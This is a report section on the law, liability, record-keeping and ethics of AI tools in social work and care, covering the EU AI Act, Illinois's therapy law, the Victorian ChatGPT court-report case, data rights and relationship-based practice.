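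A score that could start the process of removing a child might, oddly, face lighter rules than software that allocates home-care hours. A council would have less room to argue for the lighter rules if its score also determined which families got a support service. The gap matters because municipalities in Denmark and Sweden have already developed tools to identify children at risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that many member states saw no need to change the list yet, partly because the high-risk rules had not started to apply.

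A fall sensor that alerts a home's own staff does not obviously fit the list either. It could still be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of another regulated product, that needs an outside assessor's approval. Its use could also become high-risk if the care home evaluates night workers on how fast they respond to alerts, because the list covers tools for monitoring staff performance. Emotion recognition is also on the list, but the Act's introductory text treats pain as a physical state, not an emotion.

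Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The supplier must therefore do much of the work of oversight before any practitioner sees an output.

Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers before it introduces such a system at work, and tell people when a system on the list helps make decisions about them. A council that allowed two minutes for each complicated case would struggle to show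 that it gave its staff enough support.

Care organisations can take on the supplier's duties too. If a municipality turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking home care applications, it may become the "provider", the Act's word for the supplier. The original supplier can't rely on a line in its terms of service ruling out high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them. The European Commission says limits on use must be clear and consistent across all the supplier's materials.

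These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private care home could therefore keep using an older staff-monitoring tool indefinitely without these duties. The amendments also weakened the Act's training requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

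### Illinois's limits on AI in therapy

Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. The Act regulates the use of AI by licensed therapists, including social workers, but does not cover physicians. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate treatment plans only if a therapist reviews and approves them.

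Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. They can also use it to write therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find outside services for a client. If the tool records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice of the tool's purpose and agree in writing. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement does not count, and the client can withdraw consent.

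Some ordinary notes could be hard to classify. If an AI transcription tool adds "the client was anxious" when the client did not say so, it has arguably detected a mental state. A therapist could reduce this risk by setting the tool to record only what people said and adding her own impressions afterwards.

Under the Act, the professional keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Responsibility for data use is a heavy burden for a therapist in a large clinic who cannot see where the supplier stores her recordings. Fines of up to $10,000 per violation can apply to companies as well as individuals, but the Act doesn't require the supplier of a note-taking tool to test it or report its faults. The Act also requires review but doesn't define an adequate one.

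California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, regulates the product more directly by barring AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

### Negligence and who pays

If a faulty note or missed alert harms someone, a claim for compensation in England will often be for negligence. The injured person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm through that failure. Courts judge professionals by what a responsible body of their colleagues would accept as proper practice, provided that view is logical. Approving drafts without reading them is not automatically reasonable, even if many social workers do it.

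Guidance that isn't law can still help a court decide what was reasonable. Sutton Council's May 2026 procedure for adult social care staff noted that there was no statutory guidance on AI in their field. The national guidance published in November is non-statutory, but a council that ignored it would still have to explain why.

The home clearly owed a duty of care to the resident who lay on the floor until breakfast. Her lawyer would ask whether a reasonable home, with the same evidence about the monitors, would have stopped its night checks. The home might not have to pay for a hip broken in the fall if a night check would not have prevented it, but it could still be liable for the harm caused by several hours on the floor.

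The mother in the suicide example would find it harder to win a negligence claim. Distress alone is not usually enough, so she might need to show a recognised psychiatric illness. Councils don't owe every family a duty of care just because they have child-protection powers, though they may owe one if they take on responsibility for someone or make her situation worse. Data protection law may help her more, because it allows compensation for distress caused by a breach, such as failing to take proper steps to keep data accurate.

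Under vicarious liability, employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An injured person can therefore usually claim against the council or care home, which has insurance. The employer can still be liable when an employee breaks its AI policy. A home carer who writes her notes with a banned chatbot is still writing notes for her job, so her agency could well be liable. The agency could also be negligent itself if it gave her no training or time. Discipline is separate from compensation, so a regulator can still sanction a social worker when her council pays the claim.

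The injured person usually has no contract with the supplier, so she would need to prove negligence or use product liability law. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A fall-detecting lamp is clearly a product, but software sold on its own may not be. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it would not help someone whose only loss was embarrassment over a false record.

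A contract can leave the care organisation paying for the supplier's mistake. Suppose a council pays a family £300,000 and its contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of £50,000. Even if the supplier caused the whole problem, the council would lose at least £250,000. If the contract also requires users to check every output, the supplier can argue that the council caused the harm by checking badly.

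Under English law, a supplier cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and courts can reject many other exclusions as unreasonable. But a court may be reluctant to reject exclusions that a large council negotiated itself. A council could ask for a higher limit on the supplier's liability, and for full compensation when the supplier knew about a fault and failed to warn its customers. A small care home may have to accept the supplier's standard terms or choose another product.

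### Recording and the right to refuse

UK data protection law does not always require consent to record a visit. An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, and councils can often rely on their public duties instead. Consent is a poor basis when someone needs care from the organisation that is asking, because they may not feel free to say no. The council must still tell the person what it is recording and why.

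When a council relies on its public duties as the legal basis for processing someone's data, that person can object, and the council must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It will rarely have such reasons for AI transcription, because the social worker can take notes by hand. The council's duty to assess someone under the Care Act doesn't depend on their agreeing to be recorded, so a person who objects should get the same assessment without a recording and without a longer wait.

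If a man with dementia cannot decide whether to be recorded, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires those deciding for him to act in his best interests and consider his wishes. Saving the social worker time is not enough by itself to justify the recording. The social worker also needs to tell the other people in the room about it. His daughter might agree at first but object when the conversation turns to her own health, so the social worker should be ready to stop recording.

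A bedroom sensor can be harder to refuse. If a home has replaced its night checks with sensors, a resident who refuses one may get no checks at all. To give her a real choice, the home has to keep enough staff to look in on her at night.

### Whether people can do the oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that many oversight rules make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the rules require. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. Yet the promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. If the tool then causes harm, its makers and the agency that bought it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

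This criticism applies well to the EU's draft exemption for interview summaries, under which a tool is exempt from the high-risk rules partly because an official can check its work, whether or not officials catch its mistakes. But oversight does not always fail. Allegheny's screeners, who had their own source of information, partly corrected for scores that were too low. A practitioner with such a source has a much better chance of catching mistakes than one who sees only the tool's output.

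The law could therefore require evidence that oversight works, as Green proposes. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence for any human oversight they propose, before the public can review the plan. For an AI transcription tool, the supplier could plant errors in its output and test how many social workers catch in the five minutes they would have at work. If they caught only a third of the serious errors, a council could not honestly tell a court or a family that social workers' review made the tool safe.

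Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which regulators could interpret as requiring test results. At the moment, suppliers would find it much easier to produce a training slide about automation bias than those results. UK ministers could also use their power to define meaningful human involvement. For example, they could make regulations that discount a review if the reviewer has no authority to change the decision or no access to the information behind it.

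A home with 20 residents cannot run such tests itself, but suppliers could pay for independent ones and share the results with all their customers. People may check more carefully in a test than after five home visits, so larger organisations would need to examine samples of their ordinary work too. Regulators would have to decide how many missed errors are acceptable, preferably by comparison with notes and decisions made without AI.

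For a fall monitor, the home would instead have to show how many falls the monitor and the remaining night checks find together.

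## Finding, investigating and correcting a faulty record

Some false statements will get into care records however carefully a council tests its tools. Someone then has to notice each one, work out where it came from and correct every copy. A case in Victoria, Australia, shows how difficult this can be even when the worker admits using AI. The main account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator. In about September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court.

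### The doll in the court report

Police had charged a young child's parents with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court removed the child under interim orders, and the report was meant to help it decide on long-term arrangements. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the family's strengths because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also described sexually violent behaviour only as "alleged misconduct".

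Reports of this type cover a family's strengths as well as the risks, which may be why ChatGPT described the toy as a strength. This made the child look safer in a document written to explain why the child needed protection.

The worker's manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of a hearing, noticed the strange wording and the weak risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

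The manager should have caught this error without a recording, because the two passages about the doll contradict each other. If the error had been a softened phrase in otherwise ordinary prose, the lawyer would probably have missed it too.

### What the department could not find out

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make documents look more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this because its logs showed who had opened the ChatGPT website, but not what they typed or what ChatGPT produced.

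OVIC therefore had to decide on the balance of probabilities, and concluded that the worker had entered names. Colleagues had seen the worker enter names while demonstrating the tool, and names appeared throughout the passages that looked AI-written. OVIC also doubted that someone trying to save time would remove every name and put it back afterwards. The worker had resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

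Senior staff then reread 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. They looked for American spelling, ornate language and unusually positive descriptions. Reviewers sometimes disagreed, because the unit's practice was poor in other ways and a bad paragraph could have come from ChatGPT or from a worker. The true number of AI-assisted cases could therefore be higher or lower than 100. Some staff may write ornate prose themselves, and a worker who asked ChatGPT for plain Australian English could have escaped notice.

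The department judged that none of the other cases affected a risk assessment as badly as the first. OVIC agreed about the nine examples it saw. Rereading all 796 cases would take one person about 21 working weeks, assuming an hour per case. If the unit had labelled its AI drafts, staff could have found them with a search.

### The findings and the order

Before the incident, the department had general policies on technology, online courses on privacy and a code of conduct. It had told managers about the risks of generative AI in three sessions in May 2023 and expected them to pass this on. It had no specific rules on AI, no training for other staff and no technical blocks. It issued its first AI guidance on 25 October 2023, weeks after the worker drafted the report.

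The department pointed out that the worker had broken its technology policy. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to learn how to use a new kind of tool from general rules. It found that the department itself had seriously breached two privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and disclosure.

The order, dated 3 September 2024, required the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for work. The department also had to block 15 named products, check regularly for new ones and prevent the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had to keep these controls in place until 5 November 2026 and send OVIC four progress reports during that time. Breaking the order would be a criminal offence.

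The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also maintained that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff doing this.

The ban was reasonable for an employer that could not see how its staff were using ChatGPT, though it could not block ChatGPT on their own phones. In April 2024 the department had emailed nearly 900 employees who had opened ChatGPT, about 13% of its workforce, to ask for examples of safe use, and ten replied. Because the department knows so little about private use, it will find it hard to tell whether the ban has worked.

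In October 2024 an opposition member asked the children's minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, to guarantee that the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. Blandthorn said the department was implementing the order but did not give the guarantee (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024). She could not honestly have given it, because the reviewers were so often unsure.

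OVIC updated its guidance on public and workplace AI tools in February 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Its later guidance, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), cites the child protection case and treats personal information generated by AI as newly collected. So a department has to take reasonable steps to make sure that what a chatbot writes about a mother is accurate, even if the worker never typed her name.

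### Why few cases come to light

Few published court decisions deal with AI-assisted care records. The clearest English example is *Cornwall County Council v M*, which the Family Court in Truro heard in September 2026. An independent social worker had written five assessments of parents and relatives for the court. She said she had used Copilot in a limited way, not for her professional analysis, and had reviewed her reports.

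Later reports nevertheless contained leftover comments from Copilot, according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026). One comment described a new version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or improve grammar and spelling. He also said that experts' duty to declare help from third parties could apply to AI.

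Halving a report involves much more than correcting grammar, because it means choosing which facts to drop. The leftover comments suggest that the social worker did not read the final text closely, but they do not show that anything she reported about the family was false.

Courts have caught far more errors in legal arguments than in care records. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October. A lawyer can find out within minutes that a cited case does not exist by looking it up, but no database can show whether a mother mentioned suicide during a home visit.

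Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases with AI problems this year. In one, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The police force took the officer off frontline duty. The case came to light because the officer's instruction to Copilot survived, which often doesn't happen when AI helps write a care record.

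The small number of public cases is poor evidence that AI errors in care records are rare. Family courts sit mostly in private and publish only some of their judgments. Ombudsmen and professional regulators usually depend on complaints, and a family cannot complain about an AI error it does not know about. Even when a regulator disciplines a social worker for a false record, its decision may not mention AI if nobody kept the draft.

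### What an investigator needs

In the earlier example of the false sentence about a mother's suicidal thoughts, the finished note alone cannot show who was at fault. Other evidence could help in these ways:

| Evidence | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Audio | Whether the mother mentioned suicide |
| Transcript | Whether the speech software misheard her or the language model added the statement |
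| First draft | Whether the tool or the social worker wrote the sentence |
| Edit history | What the social worker changed and when she approved the note |
| Tool version and instructions | Whether a recent update or a badly designed form contributed |
| Label on AI-drafted text | Which other records to check for the same fault |

An investigator should interpret the edit history carefully. If a social worker approved a 900-word note 40 seconds after opening it, she almost certainly did not read it all, because that would take nearly four minutes at 240 words a minute. But a note that stayed open for ten minutes could have sat on the screen while she took a phone call. The investigator should also check how many drafts she had to review that evening.

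Running the same transcript through the tool again may produce a good note. But if the supplier has the exact version of the tool and the instructions it was given, it could run the transcript 200 times and count how often the false sentence appears. Three appearances would suggest a rate of about 1.5%.

If a social worker rewrites half of an AI-written sentence, labelling the whole sentence as AI text would be misleading. It is simpler to label the note as an AI draft that a named person edited and approved, and to keep the original draft so that anyone investigating can compare it with the final note.

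### How long to keep the recording

Some AI transcription tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE called this potentially a "fatal flaw". If a council relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts as evidence that a child is at risk, and the parent denies having mentioned any, a judge without the audio has to choose between the parent's memory and a note that software drafted. The social worker may not be much help. The Transparency Project points out that she could be giving evidence months later about a note she barely recognises.

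Deleting recordings can also hurt social workers. Lefley warned that a parent could falsely claim an accurate note was wrong, knowing no recording exists to disprove the claim.

Courts in England are meant to finish care cases within 26 weeks of the application, so the audio of an early visit could be gone five months before the final hearing. English councils must normally keep the case file of a child in care until the person's 75th birthday, so a false sentence could stay on file for decades after the evidence against it is gone.

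But there are good reasons to delete recordings. UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and an hour-long recording in someone's home captures a lot that no care record needs, such as a neighbour's illness or an argument in the next room. A leak of stored recordings would be very harmful. People may also say less if they know that the council will keep recordings of their voice for years.

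The police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree a standard for family cases that also takes account of privacy and storage. It thinks suppliers are unlikely to change their tools on their own, so councils would probably have to use their contracts to require a different setting.

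It would be sensible to start the 30-day retention period when the person receives the note, instead of when the recording is made. A mother who sees a false sentence could then dispute it while the audio still exists. If the council keeps only the transcript, it has no way to show that the speech software misheard someone. Councils could keep recordings longer when a case seems likely to go to court, store them apart from the case file and log everyone who listens. Keeping only short clips of serious statements would protect privacy better, but the clips could leave out a father correcting himself.

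### How an error spreads

Suppose the social worker's false sentence about suicidal thoughts goes into a report for a child protection meeting, a timeline of the case and a referral to another service. If staff use each of these to write two more documents that repeat the sentence, it will be in ten places, and correcting the original note will still leave it in the other nine.

The copies can also make the error look better supported. A tool that summarises the file may find the statement in three documents and write that there are "repeated concerns about suicidal thoughts", although all three came from one false sentence. By then, the words "AI draft" have probably disappeared. A new social worker would reasonably take the summary more seriously than a single note, and a risk score that draws on the same file could rise.

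Linking each statement in a summary to the oldest document that contains it would help the new social worker see that all three reports came from one visit. It would also help the council find the documents that repeat the error. Staff would still need to correct old summaries, because changing the source does not change text that a tool has already produced.

Under UK data protection law, an organisation that corrects personal data must normally tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so it needs to know who received the data. A council should also keep the false sentence visible to investigators, marked as wrong, because someone may later need to know why the family faced closer monitoring. In Victoria, the department could replace its court report, but it had no control over what OpenAI did with the information the worker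 had entered.

### Seeing and disputing a record

In the UK, a person can ask a care organisation for a copy of the information it holds about them. This is normally free, and the organisation has a month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. The mother should ask specifically for the audio, transcript and drafts as well as the finished note. The council may remove information about other people and withhold social work information if releasing it would be likely to cause serious harm.

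She can then ask the council to correct anything inaccurate or add anything missing, and the same time limits apply. While the council checks a disputed statement, she can ask it to limit how it uses the information. She can also ask it to keep a recording she needs for a legal claim. These rights are of little use if the council deletes the audio before she learns of the error.

Opinions are harder to correct than facts. Whether the mother mentioned suicidal thoughts is a matter of fact, but "she seemed evasive" may accurately record what the social worker believed. The council might keep such a line and add a note that the mother disagrees. It should not keep a sentence that the tool invented and add the same kind of note, because that would present a software fault as a difference of opinion. If the council refuses to correct the record, she can complain to the ICO or go to court. She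 can also complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman about how the council handled her case.

A child has the same rights over their data, but a young child cannot use them. In England, older children can make a request if they understand what it means, and Scottish law presumes that children of 12 or over have that understanding. A parent can usually ask on a younger child's behalf, but this does not protect the child when the parent's interests conflict with theirs. The Victorian report made the parents look better than the evidence did, so they had little reason to challenge the passage about the toys, and the child was too young to know about it. In English care cases, the court normally appoints a guardian to represent the child, and the guardian is better placed to look for errors that favour the parents.

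Someone with dementia may not remember the conversation or may be unable to make a request. A relative has no automatic right to make one for them, though an attorney or court-appointed deputy with the relevant authority can. For a care assessment in England, the council must arrange an independent advocate if the person would have substantial difficulty taking part and has nobody suitable to help. If a resident does object, staff may attribute the disagreement to dementia.

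Formal requests are therefore a poor main safeguard for people with dementia. A care assistant could instead read the note back to the resident soon after writing it. In the earlier example, the resident could have explained at two o'clock that she left her lunch because of her daughter's cake, not a poor appetite. By the evening she might have forgotten, and the next shift might already be watching her weight.

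## What relationship work contributes and what software does to it

Relationship work is the part of care that depends on knowing people, listening to them and earning their trust. When a care assistant reads a note back to a resident, for example, she learns about the daughter's cake only if the resident feels like telling her. Most people who write about AI in care want to leave this work to humans. Blackmore (2026), a director at Social Work England, says she isn't worried about AI replacing relationships that take months or years to build, "because it can't". That may be true, but it needs an argument, and some of the usual reasons are much stronger than others. Some also weaken as software improves.

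### Care ethics and relationship-based practice

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four stages: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. These stages call for attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, respectively.

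A bedroom sensor can detect much of what carers would otherwise have to notice themselves. But a home can log that staff answered an alert in three minutes even if nobody asked the resident whether she got the help she wanted. Tronto treats competence as a moral requirement, so her account doesn't always favour people over machines. A kind carer who forgets to give a resident her tablets has not cared for her well, and software that reminds him improves her care.

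Nel Noddings put more weight on the relationship in *Caring* (1984). In her account, the carer gives the other person her full attention and puts that person's aims ahead of her own for a while. The caring is complete only when the other person recognises it in some way. By this standard, staff could wash, feed and monitor a resident perfectly and still not care for her, if she feels that nobody has noticed her. This seems too demanding as a general rule, because a man who wants a quick, competent wash without conversation is surely well cared for when he gets it.

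In social work, Gillian Ruch argued in 2005 that social workers come to understand a family through their relationship with it, which makes the relationship part of the assessment. She also thought that social workers need time and support to reflect on their own reactions. For example, a social worker who is afraid of a father may avoid asking about him without realising why.

Eileen Munro's 2011 government-commissioned review of child protection in England found that rules, targets and recording demands had crowded out relationship work. She recommended dropping the fixed deadlines for assessments. Many of those demands came through computer systems, so software was affecting relationships in social work long before it could write case notes.

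For *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed about 100 people, including therapists, doctors, teachers and chaplains. She calls what they do connective labour, which means understanding another person's feelings and showing that understanding so that the person feels seen. Many of them said that scripts, checklists and data entry were already making this work harder. Interviews like these are good evidence of what practitioners think they contribute, but not of how much that contribution helps the people they work with.

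### What people will tell someone they trust

Software can summarise a file, but the file may lack the most important fact because the person hasn't told anyone. For the NSPCC's *No One Noticed, No One Heard* (2013), Debbie Allnock and Pam Miller interviewed 60 young adults who had experienced abuse as children. Most had tried to tell someone at the time, often indirectly, and many found that adults missed the hint or did nothing. They had wanted someone to notice and ask. The study relied on memories and didn't compare trusted adults with strangers, but it suggests that disclosure depends heavily on how the listener behaves.

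However, some people tell a machine more than they would tell a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed the interviewer was automatic were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was controlling it. A man who is ashamed of his drinking might also find a screen easier to talk to. In child protection, though, he would know that the council was going to read his answers, which could remove most of the advantage.

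With an AI transcription tool, the social worker is still in the room, but the conversation is recorded. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the CELCIS webinar that some children were uncomfortable with this because they had bad memories of recorded police interviews. In Dumfries and Galloway, the people who refused the tool were parents or carers. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service there, thought children might be more likely to go along with it because of the imbalance of power, so a low number of refusals from children is weak evidence that they don't mind.

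Koeszegi found that introducing a recording tool in Austria created tensions between care workers and residents. Nobody seems to have measured whether people disclose more or less when an AI scribe is running. They could disclose less, but they could also disclose more, since a social worker who isn't typing may be easier to talk to.

### Knowing what is normal for someone

A quiet evening is more noteworthy in a man who usually tells jokes at dinner than in one who rarely speaks. In a study of American nursing home residents, Boockvar, Brodie and Lachs (2000) found that nursing assistants noticed changes in behaviour an average of about five days before anyone recorded an illness in the medical chart. The assistants had less training than the nurses and doctors but spent more time with the residents.

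This advantage shrinks as tools collect longer histories. A sensor may have a year of data on the sleep of a resident whom the agency carer met only this morning. People still have an advantage when the explanation lies outside the data, for example if the resident slept badly because it was the anniversary of his wife's death. But a colleague could write even that in his record, and software could use it next year.

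Familiarity can also mislead. Munro (1999) analysed 45 British inquiry reports on child abuse and found that social workers were slow to revise their view of a family when new evidence contradicted it. A social worker who has known and liked a mother for two years may find it hard to believe that she has hurt her child. A supervisor who has never met the mother may judge the evidence better. A tool that listed facts that contradict the social worker's current view could also help, provided it got them right.

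### Writing a record as part of thinking about it

Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text, including emails. Automating this writing is an obvious gain if it is mostly administration, but it also has a drawback if writing helps a social worker think, as Andrew Reece argued in CARE's article. CELCIS's webinar *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026) includes a stronger version of this argument from the academic Paul Michael Garrett. According to Beth Weaver of the University of Strathclyde, Garrett thinks that analysing interactions and writing case notes are integral to how social workers make sense of a case, and that handing these tasks to AI could weaken or end that process.

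Suppose a social worker starts to write that a mother is managing well, then remembers that the fridge was empty. She can't honestly finish the sentence, so she phones the mother. If she had opened a complete draft, she might have read the same sentence and moved on. Open University guidance for students says that social workers influence what happens to people by choosing which points to emphasise. When a language model writes the draft, it selects many of those points.

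Psychologists have tested part of this claim. Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies in a 2007 review and found that people remember material they produce themselves about 0.4 standard deviations better than material they only read. Most of those studies used simple laboratory tasks. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people, mostly students, to write essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 who had used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 who had used no tools.

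Unlike these students, social workers attended the visit and have their own memory of it. The experiments therefore support the worry that a social worker will remember an AI-drafted note less well than one she wrote, but they don't show that she will make worse decisions. Remembering the note less well could matter when a lawyer questions her about it months later.

A lot of writing in social work also involves very little thought. Typing a family's address into a fourth form doesn't help a social worker understand the family. Research in Practice's *National Workload Action Group* (2025), the final report of a project on social workers' workload, says social workers should keep writing assessments and doing the analysis, but counts data entry as bureaucracy. Councils could apply the same distinction to AI by letting the tool draft the record of what people said and leaving the analysis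 section blank for the social worker to write.

Some of the social workers Bruff interviewed had found another compromise for people who didn't want to be recorded. After the visit, the social workers dictated their own account to the tool from the car. They still had to decide what mattered and put it in order, and the software only tidied up the result. This relies on memory, as handwritten notes do, but it leaves more of the thinking to the social worker than recording the visit does.

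### Whether practitioners lose skill

Nobody appears to have measured whether social workers lose skill after relying on AI. Weaver said evidence on practitioners' critical thinking was limited and that people worry most about less experienced staff. One participant in her pilot study thought a newer worker might use AI "as a bit more of a crutch".

The best-known measured result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some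 of the drop.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots mostly still flew well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what to do next. If social work is similar, staff who use AI for years will still be able to write a decent paragraph, but they may find it harder to keep track of a complicated family's circumstances and decide what the facts mean.

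A council could find out whether using an AI tool changes staff's assessment skills by asking them to write a few assessments without it each year and having experienced colleagues mark these without knowing who wrote them. It would need to compare the results with those of staff who rarely use AI, because caseloads and training can also change skills.

Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague may cause a similar loss. The Department of Health and Social Care says Peterborough's Hey Geraldine has answered over 1,200 questions and saved around 15 minutes each time, or about 300 hours in total. Some of those hours would presumably have been conversations between colleagues, and Weaver pointed to research showing that questions from peers help social workers think critically. The chatbot spares Geraldine Jinks from answering the same question about grab rails every week, but a new worker who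 never has to ask her may not hear about the client who refused to use one.

### Reasons that survive better software

In the long run, accuracy is a poor reason to insist on people, because tools may come to make fewer mistakes than practitioners. Other reasons depend less on how good the tool is.

| Reason for keeping a person | Effect of better software |
|---|---|
| The tool makes mistakes | Weakens the reason, and could reverse it |
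| A practitioner knows what is normal for someone | Weakens it as tools collect more history |
| People disclose more to someone they trust | Weakens it for some people, who already prefer a machine |
| Practitioners need to keep their skills | Staff practise less, but also have fewer errors to catch |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Little or none |
| People want someone to care about them | Little or none, for those who want this |

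Even if a tool could tell perfectly whether a man can wash safely without help, he would still be entitled to ask why the council cut his care as a result. He might accept the prediction but argue that the council has its priorities wrong, because he would rather give up help with cooking than help with his bath. He needs to put this to someone who can change the decision and must defend it if she doesn't.

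Software faces no consequences if its explanation of the decision is false, though that explanation might well be clearer than a tired council officer's. Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, points out that a chatbot is not subject to a licensing board, a code of ethics or a supervisor.

This is a strong argument for having a person answer for every serious decision, but it doesn't show that she must know the man well. A manager who has never met him could answer for the decision if she had the power to change it and had studied his case. The argument for relationships has to rest on something else, such as people's wish for someone to care about them.

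Experiments on empathy suggest that this wish concerns more than kind words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard if they learned the reply came from AI. In nine studies by Rubin and colleagues (2025), more than 6,000 participants all received AI-written replies, and they rated a reply as more empathic when told a human had written it. Better wording can't close this gap, because the wording was the same. People seemed to value that somebody had taken the trouble to understand them.

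A council that sent AI-written condolences in a social worker's name could therefore comfort a family until the family found out. The gap might shrink as people get used to AI.

Some people already feel a bond with a chatbot. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a four-week trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The symptoms of those who used Therabot improved more than those of people on a waiting list, and users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists. The trial didn't directly compare Therabot with a human therapist. Lloyd gives examples of chatbots doing harm, including one that suggested a fictional user recovering from methamphetamine addiction take "a small hit". These are serious failures of accuracy and safety, but developers can reduce them.

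People can fail to care too. A home carer with 15 minutes to wash and feed someone may have no attention left. If being cared about matters, that is as much a reason to pay for longer visits as to be wary of software.

### The hours in Swindon

Supporters of AI transcription say it helps relationships by giving practitioners more time for people. The figures ministers quote come from Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). Nineteen social workers and one support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024, and the council reported that they spent 63% less time on administration.

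| Part of a Care Act assessment | Before | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the person | 1 h 30 min | 35 min | 55 min |
| Write-up | 4 h | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Total | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 5 min | 3 h 25 min |

The Department of Health and Social Care puts the new conversation at 30 minutes, not 35, which makes the total two hours and the saving three and a half hours. On either figure, about an hour of the saving came from a shorter conversation with the person. The assessment got much shorter, but the share of it that social workers spent talking with the person hardly changed, going from 27% before the trial to 28% afterwards on Swindon's own numbers.

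Some of the lost hour was probably typing. Morgan said that in some complex meetings, staff had lost 30% to 40% of the time to taking notes. If the same was true of Swindon's 90-minute conversations, removing the note-taking would leave 54 to 63 minutes of talk, with 19 to 28 minutes of the reduction still unexplained. The cases in the trial may have been simpler, or social workers may have asked fewer questions.

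A shorter assessment may suit some people, such as a tired woman of 88 who is glad to finish in half an hour. But another woman might take 50 minutes to mention that her son hits her, and a 35-minute assessment would have ended by then. Before counting the shorter time as a benefit, a council should check whether assessors still identify as many needs, and whether more people come back within a few months because the first assessment missed something.

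### Other estimates, and being present

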